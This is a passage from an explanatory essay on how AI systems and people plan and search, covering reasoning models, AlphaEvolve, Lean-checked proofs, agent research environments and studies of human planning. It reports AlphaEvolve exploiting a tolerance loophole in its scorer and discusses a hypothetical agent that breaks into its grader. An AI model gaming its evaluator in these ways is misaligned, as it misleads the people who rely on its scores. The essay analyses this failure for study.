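Gemma moves information about the rhyme from the rhyming word to the line break, even though a model that can look back at the rhyming word has little need to store the rhyme elsewhere. In the early layers, Gemma's choice of rhyme depends on the rhyming word, and around layer 30 the influence shifts to the line break. Five attention heads account for about 90 percent of the effect that patching the line break can produce. This figure is rough because the main test used only five pairs of prompts, with twenty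 samples for each, but the contrast between the models is large.

*What's the plan?* tested many models with simpler steering methods and found that steering could change both the rhyme of a couplet and the answer to a question. The interpretation depends on where the experimenter steers. If changing the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, the model may have formed a plan from that word, or it may just use that word later, when it produces the rhyme. Neither explanation requires the model to compare different endings for the second line.

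### Plans before and after reasoning

Couplets are short, whereas a language model acting as an agent has to choose a series of actions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate grids with walls (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). The model could see the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before it moved.

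Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, with the walls blurred and the agent and goal usually close to their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. This suggests that many failures came from errors in the world model rather than in the choice of route. However, the figure overstates how many mistakes the map explains. In an open grid, about half of all moves bring the agent nearer to its goal, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance.

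The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, using activations from either just before or just after the reasoning. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time with activations from before the reasoning and 66.5 percent with those from after, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But for sequences of five or more moves, the decoder did better with activations from before the reasoning. With those, it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing.

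These results are hard to interpret as a stored plan. If the goal is far down and to the right, a decoder can guess a run of moves from that alone, even if the model hasn't chosen a route. The decoding evidence is also observational. When Arghal and colleagues patched single layers at the positions they had decoded from, the model's moves didn't change. To change them, they had to patch all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it outputs a move. The study decoded only the sequence the model went on to carry out, so it doesn't show whether the model considered and rejected others.

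Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations represent from the general layout towards the next move. By the time it acts, the model can also read its plan in the text it has just written, so it may have less need to keep the later steps in its activations.

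## How do current AI systems solve new problems that take hours or days?

GPT-OSS-20B wrote out its reasoning before each move on the grid, and most leading models now do the same on hard problems. A model can read what it has written, so it can try an idea in text, find that it fails and try another. Developers also build programs that have a model make many attempts at once or that score the results. These searches are easier to study than any search inside a network because they leave behind text, scores and code. They have also produced new solutions, including answers to mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

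### Searching in writing

Suppose a model has to make 33 from the numbers 2, 5, 9 and 10, using each once. It might first try 10 × 2 + 9 + 5, see that the result is 34, and then try 5 × 9 − 10 − 2, which gives 33. Within one answer, the model has generated two candidates and tested each against the target. It stops at the first success and the arithmetic is exact, so the optimizer's curse doesn't arise.

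Developers mostly train models to do this through reinforcement learning rather than programming the behavior. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model did on attempts that earned a reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model called R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model began to write longer reasoning and recheck its own steps, and its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent.

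*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) provides causal evidence that the backtracking helps. The researchers trained two small models on number puzzles like the one above. One reached about 60 percent accuracy and the other about 30 percent. The better model already tended to check its work and backtrack before this training. When the researchers first trained the weaker model on examples of checking and backtracking, it caught up, even when the examples ended in wrong answers.

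On an open research problem, the model has no target number to check its work against, so it has to judge for itself whether each step is sound. The misunderstanding that produced a bad step may also lead the model to approve it. A model may also consider more ideas than it writes down, because models do part of their planning in their activations. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of 37 benchmarks without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4.

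### Many attempts at one proof

The simplest way to search with a model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 64 answers per problem, this raised R1-Zero's competition score to 86.7 percent. The method selects among candidates without scoring any of them, and it works only when different attempts can produce the same short answer. It is poorly suited to proofs, because two proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common.

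OpenAI has used models to check one another's proofs. One example is the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points joined by lines. According to the conjecture, any network has a collection of loops in which every line lies on exactly two loops, provided no single line's removal would cut one part of the network off from another. In a cube, for example, the edges around the six faces form such a collection. The conjecture had been open for about 50 years when, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved it in just under an hour, using 64 copies of itself in parallel.

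In *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, OpenAI instructed a root agent to start other agents on substantially different approaches and to keep most of them from knowing which approach was currently the favorite. The root agent kept a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and moved agents away from crowded ones. Other agents searched every candidate proof for specific mistakes, such as a loop that uses the same edge twice or an argument that assumes a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

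Several of the instructions are meant to prevent errors in evaluation. A proof attempt often reduces the conjecture to a single missing lemma, which looks like progress even when the lemma is as hard to prove as the conjecture. OpenAI told the agents to mark such routes as blocked and reopen them only if they had a materially new idea. Without this rule, a search that favors elegant partial results might keep returning to the same blocked route.

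People can also be the evaluators, and they make mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on ten research-level problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. OpenAI thought at least five proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its proof of the second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. Such mistakes can happen even when nobody tries to fool the judges, because a wrong proof that looks right is more likely to be selected than one that looks wrong.

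### Evolving programs against a score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces these judges with an automatic scorer. A person supplies a starting program and some code that can run any candidate program and return a number. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks earlier programs from a database, favoring high scores but keeping some variety.
2. A language model reads these programs and their scores and proposes changes.
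3. The scorer runs the changed program.
4. The database stores the result for later rounds.

In this way AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Its developers said that it needed only thousands of samples from the language model, while an earlier system, FunSearch, had needed millions. Better proposals had reduced the amount of search, as in Turner's argument about learned habits.

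That count leaves out a second layer of search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, often having it evolve programs that were themselves search methods. One call to the language model could then produce a program that tested millions of mathematical objects on its own.

AlphaEvolve was also very good at finding loopholes in its scorers. One problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first scorer accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny tolerance. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, which kept the differences in distance within that tolerance. For example, eight corners in two tiny clusters of four would pass, because each corner is almost equally far from all four corners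 in the other cluster.

The researchers anticipated a similar loophole in the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A computer represents the sofa's movement as a list of positions, so a scorer that checked only those positions could miss the sofa cutting through a wall between one and the next. The researchers gave credit only for parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole time. With this scorer, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the largest sofa known.

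The polygon case is evaluator exploitation in a working system whose design is close to Turner and Baker's actor and grader. A language model proposes programs to raise a score, and the search quickly found a common kind of fault in the scorer. People could see from the polygons what had happened and could repair the scorer with exact arithmetic or worst-case bounds, but Maria has no comparable way to repair her estimate of how Saturday will go.

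### Proof checkers

A sound proof checker leaves much less to exploit. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which each step of a proof has to follow from definitions, assumptions and earlier results by fixed rules. Let g be the share of attempted proofs that are correct, and let f be the probability that a judge accepts an incorrect one. If the judge accepts all the correct proofs, then:

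share of accepted proofs that are correct = g / ( g + (1 − g) f )

Most of the assembled plans that passed Maria's check were bad, because the check accepted one in a hundred bad plans (f = 0.01) and fewer than one in a hundred plans were good. If f is zero, every accepted proof is correct, no matter how many attempts the search makes or how strange they are.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a search like AlphaZero's. A network proposes the next step of a proof and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search follows the promising branches. Lean carries out each step and returns what is left to prove. If the network overrates a branch, the search may spend hours on it, but this can't produce a false theorem because Lean won't accept an unfinished proof.

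For its hardest problems, AlphaProof has no solved examples close enough to learn from, so it generates millions of variants of the problem and trains on them for days before it solves the original. This makes the distinction between search and policy less clear, because the network learns from the variants AlphaProof solves. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after people had translated them into Lean.

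In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search towards one that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So a person chose at least some of the directions, but this description doesn't include how many other arguments he and Claude dropped.

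The statement of the theorem remains exploitable. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, concerns positive whole numbers. If somebody leaves out the word "positive", the statement becomes false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a program searching for a disproof will find this at once. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that experts still had to check that the theorem in Alpöge's Lean proof was the one people meant. Because the statement is short, they could do so without reading 17 million lines.

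Lean also doesn't check whether anybody can understand a proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The theorem is still true, but if mathematicians also want to know why it is true, they would want a scorer to measure more than validity.

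### Research without a score

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (Du and Chung, 2026) studied this kind of research with Station, an environment in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. Three used Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used GPT-5.5. Each run lasted 300 rounds, without internet access or human help.

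One task was to determine, as Bush and colleagues had, whether the Sokoban network forms plans and whether those plans guide its moves. Du and Chung gave the agents the trained network but withheld the paper's findings, which they had divided into eleven parts. On average, the agents recovered 75.8 percent of the findings. They were better at reading plans from the network's activations than at changing the plans, and they missed that the network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

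Across three such tasks, Station recovered 62.7 percent of the withheld findings. A system from OpenAI in which one agent delegates to others recovered 15.4 percent with the same amount of experiment time. AI Scientist-v2, which organizes its experiments as a tree search, recovered 14.4 to 20.6 percent, depending on the model it used. The models' training data may have included the Sokoban work, since Bush and colleagues published it in 2025, but this wouldn't explain why Station did so much better than other systems using the same models.

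The agents had to evaluate their directions without a metric. Each submitted a proposal to a supervising agent, explaining why its direction mattered and promising to pursue it for a fixed time. Every 50 rounds, GPT-5.5 reassessed each agent's work, often from a human researcher's point of view. When Du and Chung removed both the proposals and the reassessments, the agents recovered 57.9 percent of the Sokoban findings, and the average project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds.

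This is relevant to premise 4, that more capable agents compare more or better candidates. The system did better when its agents changed direction less often. They had been giving up on hard questions before experiments could show whether those questions were worth pursuing. The evidence is weak, though, because Du and Chung only removed the two mechanisms together, on this one task, with three runs.

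The agents' judgment was still poor. They drifted towards questions that were easy to make progress on, which Du and Chung call the *streetlight effect*, after the habit of searching where the light is good. In a task about how networks represent and forget information over time, the agents often worked on raising memory performance, which has a clear score, and neglected the explanation. One of the Sokoban paper's authors also rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that the agents overrated many of their own plans. They wasted effort as a result, but no plan in these runs appears to have been chosen because of a wildly inflated score.

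### How long are the tasks?

The nonprofit METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, where length is the time human experts need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers find this length by fitting a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated these measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

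Progress is weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models may need a reliable evaluator while they work, or they may have lacked one during training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when answers can't be scored automatically. Mathematics and coding provide an evaluator at both stages, so METR's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

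Task lengths also look shorter in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete, without human help, the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. The figures below are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
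|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

OpenAI cautions that the rise may partly reflect changes in what its researchers assign to agents, not just greater capability. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80 percent success rate, the horizon projected from METR's benchmark is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data.

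People still do part of the planning in this work. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, so in many of these successes a person supplied some of the proposals and evaluation.

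### Was the search necessary?

These systems all generate candidates and test them, but they differ in what they compare and how reliable the test is.

| System | Candidates | Evaluator | Number tried | Where the search runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model working alone | Steps and approaches | Its own checks | Varies with the problem | Written reasoning |
| R1-Zero with voting | Complete answers | Agreement among answers | 64 | Program around the model |
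| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on the cycle double cover conjecture | Approaches and proofs | Agents looking for errors | Up to 64 agents at once, over repeated rounds | Written reasoning and a program around it |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | Automatic scorer | Thousands, each of which may test millions of objects | Program around the model |
| AlphaProof | Proof steps | Learned estimates, then Lean | Many branches, plus millions of practice variants | Tree search around the network |
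| Station | Research directions | The agents' own judgment | Six agents over 300 rounds | Written reasoning and a shared environment |

Generating and testing is a practical way to solve new, long problems, but developers would have good reasons to use it even if other methods worked. Copies of a model can run in parallel, a checker can discard most bad attempts with little computation, and a company that wants a proof has no reason to stop at one try. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture doesn't show that a single agent would have failed. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* credits the instruction not to give up, but finding out which parts of the prompt mattered would require runs that leave those parts out.

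Other successes involved less visible search. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI settled the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, with a straightforward query to a chatbot. The chatbot may have tried and abandoned many approaches before it answered, but nobody had to build a search around it. A better policy can also help. OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems while the model was still in training. It solved two of them at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training continued. OpenAI sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, so both more search and a better policy may have contributed.

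A finished proof gives little indication of how its author found it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. If a field has a thousand known techniques, there are about 166 million ways to choose three of them. The same proof could result from testing many of these combinations or from training that gave the system a good sense of which techniques belong together.

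A better test would give the same model the same open problem with and without the freedom to backtrack and retry. The experiment by Gandhi and colleagues comes closest, but it used small models and short puzzles, and it changed how the models learned as well as how they answered. Even if a model failed without backtracking, this would show only that that particular model needed to search, because a problem that is new to one agent may not be new to another.

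## How do people plan?

People solve new, long problems, and both sides of the dispute cite them as evidence. Turner reported that he considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, while Dai pointed out that people still reason their way into cults and crazy ideologies. A person leaves behind much less evidence of planning than a program that stores every attempt, so psychologists give people a task, fit several mathematical models to their choices and see which model predicts those choices best.

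*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how people plan. It defines planning as mentally simulating possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value, and most of the models it describes search a tree of possible actions. So the field partly assumes premise 3, that something in the agent compares candidates by how good they look. The experiments are better evidence of how much people compare than of whether they could manage without comparing.

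### Habits and plans in the same choice

The best-known experiment is the *two-step task*, which 17 people played for 201 rounds each in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011). In each round, the player chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70 percent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 percent of the time. The player then chose between that screen's two options, whose chances of paying out changed slowly over the session.

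Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. A player picks A, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins. Reward strengthens the habit of doing whatever came before it, so a player who acts from habit will tend to pick A again in the next round. A player who uses a world model will pick B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue screen. Psychologists call the first strategy *model-free* and the second *model-based*.

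The players' choices reflected both strategies. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two, the median weight was 61 percent for model-free values and 39 percent for model-based ones. Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, also followed a mixture, although the researchers had expected it to follow the model-free values alone. The model-based signal was stronger in players whose choices showed more planning.

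Later researchers have questioned what the task measures. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, some argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner can look like a planner, and others that a planner who misunderstands the task can seem to act out of habit. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original task gave players little incentive to plan, so the 39 percent may be a poor guide to what people do when planning earns them more. People also simulate outcomes when they receive a reward or rest between rounds, and these simulations may shape their habits, as experience does. If so, people do some amortized planning.

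A two-step task leaves little room for a plan that is partly simulated and partly habitual. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, added a third step. They tested the idea that people simulate the first k steps of a plan and use a stored value for everything after that:

value of an action = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r₍k−1₎ + γ^k H

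Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the predicted rewards, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and H is the habitual value of whatever the person would do after step k. If k is zero, the person acts from pure habit.

Two groups of 15 people played about 400 rounds. One group had two seconds for each choice and the other had 0.7 seconds. For the first choice in a round, the best model for both groups mixed full planning with a shorter kind, in which people simulated one step and then used stored values. The model did not include pure habit. The group with less time relied more on the shorter kind. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, and AlphaZero's search combines simulation with learned values in much the same way. Stored values come from earlier experience, so they may be badly wrong for a plan that leads to an unfamiliar situation. Maria might simulate Saturday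 morning in detail and then assume that the afternoon will be fine because afternoons with her friends usually are.

### Plans that people stop thinking about

People also stop simulating a plan when it starts to look bad. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen. Each box led to two others, and each move gained or lost a fixed number of points. The volunteers had to plan two to eight moves, with up to 256 possible sequences. Some moves carried a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140.

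When the loss was 70 and only three moves remained, people accepted it to reach the gain. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence, people tended to avoid the loss and so missed the gain. A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 percent of all choices. In the best model, which predicted 91 percent, people often stop thinking about a sequence once it reaches a large loss, which is called *pruning*, and are drawn to boxes where they have tended to win. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this didn't account for the pruning.

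Participants also pruned about as much when it lost them points as when it didn't, which suggests a reflex rather than a calculated way to save effort. Pruning requires scoring unfinished plans, so it supports premise 3. But it is a crude filter, because it makes people miss good plans that begin badly and does not remove bad plans with attractive first steps.

Another kind of experiment hides the payoffs on a map of possible routes, so that people's clicks show how they evaluate the routes. Each click reveals one payoff and is followed by a three-second wait. On one such map, about four in five clicks were on a route that looked at least as good as any other so far, compared with about half for random clicking. People tended to stop clicking once the best route was well ahead of the second best. When the largest payoffs were at the ends of the routes and people could click anywhere, they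 often looked at the ends first. These results are direct evidence that people compare routes by score, though expressing everything in points encourages them to do so.

### Practice can deepen search

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that experts searched more than beginners in four-in-a-row, the opposite of what we would expect if practice turned planning into habit. The game is a larger relative of tic-tac-toe, with a 4-by-9 board and about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions. The researchers' model of a human player scores a position by counting patterns, such as several pieces in a row. It then extends whichever sequence of moves currently looks best for both sides and drops weak branches. Like people, it sometimes overlooks a pattern.

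The model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves it hadn't been fitted to in games among 40 people, far more than guessing among the empty squares would. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared it with 22 alternatives and found that predicting people's choices well required the tree search. The squares the model searched also resembled those people looked at.

Thirty other people then played five sessions against computer opponents and gained about 90 Elo points. By the model's estimate, 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer lapses of attention. Estimated planning depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game. The researchers suggest that experts perceive the important patterns more accurately, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time. On this account, better intuition makes more search possible, much as better networks have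 strengthened chess programs that search.

The estimated depths, about four to six moves, are probably too high. Players report looking fewer moves ahead, and the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. Versions of the model that stop earlier give lower estimates, although the effect of practice remains.

Chess psychologists have disagreed for decades about the roles of pattern recognition and search. In 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones were better at reconstructing positions from memory. Later studies found that time pressure and counting backwards, both meant to disrupt search, hurt experts more than novices. Kuperwajs and colleagues conclude that there is still no detailed theory of how people plan in chess. Gobet and Waters (2023) also treat the debate as open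 in *Searching for answers*.

A game someone has just learned is a better example of a novel problem. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) proposes a model of new players called the "Intuitive Gamer". It has a simpler evaluator and looks less far ahead than a model of experienced players that searches about five moves deep. If this model is right, people search least deeply when a game is new to them, which is when premise 1 would lead us to expect the most search. They may not yet know enough about the game for a deep search to be useful.

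### Leaving most of the problem out

In the models so far, a person has the whole problem in mind and limits how much they search. People can also simplify the problem before they search. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) calls such a simplification a *construal*. For example, someone rearranging a living room might consider what happens if she pulls the coffee table but leave out the couch behind her. Her plan would work in the simplified room she imagined, but in the real room she would back into the couch.

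In the experiments, people guided a dot through a maze containing several obstacles. Let c be the set of obstacles that a person includes, π_c the best plan for a maze with only those obstacles, and U(π_c) how well that plan does in the real maze. The value of the simplification is then:

V(c) = U(π_c) − (number of obstacles in c)

Each step in the maze takes one point off the score, so an obstacle is worth including only if ignoring it would lower the score by more than one point. An obstacle far from the best route can still matter if it blocks a shortcut.

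In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of the obstacles that they should include according to the theory. In a stricter test, 78 people saw two possible obstacles and said which one had been in the maze. The theory again predicted their accuracy and confidence, even for important obstacles far from the route.

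The theory helped to predict what planners remembered even after Ho and colleagues accounted for what people remember from just looking at a maze or moving through it. To measure this, they showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no route to plan, and had 80 others follow a marked trail through the mazes. The theory also held up against ten other explanations, including that people notice obstacles only because they run into them while searching through moves.

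These results show which obstacles people attend to, but not how they choose them. Seven obstacles allow 128 simplifications, and the researchers computed their predictions by finding the best plan for each. The researchers don't suggest that people do this. If people compare simplifications by scoring the resulting plans, they are still searching, just at an earlier stage. If they learn from experience what usually matters, they can avoid much of that search, but they may overlook something that matters only this time, such as Maria's narrow landing.

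People also simplify problems by using subgoals. Huys, Faulkner and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, describe how people split hard tasks into simpler ones. Kuperwajs and colleagues report two accounts of where people make the splits. In the first, people group closely connected situations and plan between the groups. In the second, they choose subgoals that balance the quality of the plan against the mental effort of making it. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, propose that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who plans this way may compare several routes to a goal without having compared that goal with any other. But Keramati and colleagues found that a model in which rewards strengthen the pursuit of particular goals didn't explain the choices in their three-step task.

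### Which options come to mind

Most laboratory tasks show people their options on a screen, but outside the laboratory people have to think of options themselves. Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, ran nine experiments with 3,972 people on which options come to mind. They distinguish an option's *cached value*, a stored estimate of how good it has generally been, from its *context-specific value*, which a person works out for the situation at hand. They propose that cached value determines which options come to mind, and that people then choose among those options by context-specific value.

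To separate how much people generally like a dish from how well it suits the situation, the researchers asked people to imagine cooking dinner after dental surgery, when they had to avoid seeds, moist foods and anything that needed a lot of chewing. People had 30 seconds to choose a dish. They then listed every dish that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each dish on both. Among the 185 people included in the analysis, the two ratings were almost unrelated.

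Of the dishes that came to mind, 66 percent were ones people liked more than average, but only 49 percent were better than average for someone who had just had dental surgery, and 33 percent were worse. How much people generally liked a dish was about three times as strong a predictor of whether it came to mind as how well it suited someone after the surgery. People's proposals were therefore slow to adjust to an unusual situation, although their final choices took it into account. The lists depend on people's memories of what they had thought, but Morris and colleagues, like earlier researchers, found that people usually reported two to four options.

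Proposing and evaluating options may also overlap. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* argues that an option has already been partly evaluated when it comes to mind. For example, people deciding what to do don't list standing on their heads or buying seven cans of tomatoes.

Experts may compare even fewer options. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders, who said they rarely weighed one plan against another at a fire. They recognized what kind of fire it was, thought of a typical response and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw no serious problem, they went ahead. Otherwise they adjusted the plan or thought of another. The evidence is the commanders' own accounts, and most of the fires probably resembled earlier ones. Still, in these accounts the commanders evaluated plans without ranking them, since each plan only had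 to meet a standard.

Taking the first workable plan limits the optimizer's curse if the standard is low. Suppose all of a commander's options are equally good and he scores each with a standard normal error. If he takes the first one that scores above average, he will overestimate it by 0.80 standard deviations on average, however many options he has. If he scored a hundred and took the one with the highest score, he would overestimate it by 2.51. But if he holds out for a score two standard deviations above average, he will consider about 44 options before one passes, and will overestimate it by 2.37. On a new problem, few first ideas are workable, so even a planner who considers one idea at a time may have to reject many.

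### Thinking faster and thinking longer

People do evaluate plans in these experiments, but they consider few options, judge them partly by stored values, and leave out much of the problem before they start. This is close to Turner's description of his own planning. The experiments weren't designed to detect evaluator exploitation, so they don't show that people are protected from it. Most of the tasks had simple rules and fixed or visible payoffs, so no strange plan could earn a score far above its real value.

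It also doesn't show that a more capable agent would plan as narrowly. Psychologists mostly attribute the narrowness to the time and effort that thinking takes. In millions of online chess games reviewed by Kuperwajs and colleagues, players thought longer in positions where planning would help them more, and this pattern was more pronounced in stronger players. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions, where evaluating an option took one unit of time and carrying one out took 25. In the time the agent needed to evaluate every option and act once, it could act 41 times by relying on stored values alone. Unless the stored values were perfect, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 options.

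A simpler version illustrates the effect of faster thinking. Suppose the values of options follow a bell curve around zero, the agent evaluates them exactly, and it never runs out of options. If evaluating and acting take the same time as before, it gains the most value per unit of time by comparing about 11 options before each action. If it evaluates a thousand times faster but acts no faster, it should compare about 2,000. So people may compare so few options because they think slowly, and a fast AI with human-like habits of thought could have good reason to search much more widely. This supports Dai's argument about competitive pressure, at least while evaluation errors are modest.

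More thinking time doesn't always help people. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and the players didn't play measurably better with more time. According to the model, they searched deeper but also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit. An AI system might not have such lapses, so this limit may apply only to people.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long plans. Even the longest sequences covered only a few minutes of activity. Huys and colleagues asked for up to eight moves, and the puzzles in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) require planning up to eight gems ahead. Whether laboratory findings hold in natural settings, and how to model planning there in detail, are open questions according to Kuperwajs and colleagues. A house move or a research project takes hundreds of choices, and the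 overestimates from successive choices add up even when each choice is between only two or three options. People usually act on some of their choices before making the rest, so they can notice mistakes and change course, which an agent can't do if it makes every choice before acting.

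## Does every planner's evaluation step become something to exploit?

People often correct a plan after starting it, but they also judge their options beforehand, as do nearly all the programs described so far. If Turner and Baker's critique applied to everything that judges plans, it would count against almost every planner, including people.

### Choosing by a score and aiming at a score

A commenter on Turner's follow-up essay thought it conflated two situations. In one, part of an agent proposes plans and another part grades them. In the other, the agent's world model also includes the grader, and the agent looks for plans it predicts the grader will grade highly. In people, the commenter suggested, the grader is roughly the feeling that something is a good idea. Saying that people choose plans by this feeling is close to a tautology, since it means that they do what they feel motivated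 to do. Only a hedonist aims at the feeling itself, by working out how to feel as good as possible about his own thoughts.

Turner replied that he kept expecting to disagree but found nothing to disagree with. He objected to an AI whose goal is the grade itself, not to one that merely grades plans.

Turner had sketched an agent that starts with a plan, thinks of a change, predicts the consequences, and keeps the change if it expects more diamonds. He said he would turn it into a grader-optimizer by having it predict the output of its diamond-grader instead of the number of diamonds. Suppose the proposed change is to break into the grader and make it print ten million. The original agent drops the idea because it expects no extra diamonds, while the altered agent keeps it.

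Even so, the original agent's safety depends on the accuracy of its predictions. If its world model wrongly predicts that some odd procedure will yield a million diamonds, the agent will adopt that procedure, even though it isn't trying to raise its own score.

### How a search finds a model's mistakes

Robotics researchers can study this kind of failure directly, because they can carry out a plan in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction. Their world models are neural networks that learn from recordings to predict what a camera would show after a series of actions. A common planner called the *cross-entropy method* then looks for actions that lead to a goal. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a version that works as follows:

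1. The program samples 300 sequences of 25 actions from a bell curve.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence would end, and the program computes its predicted cost, the distance between that ending and the goal.
3. The program keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost and fits a new bell curve to them.
4. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the average sequence of the last bell curve.

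Nothing in this program represents its own scoring, so it can't aim at a high score in the commenter's sense. For each sequence, let c be the true cost, ĉ the predicted cost and e the model's error:

ĉ = c + e

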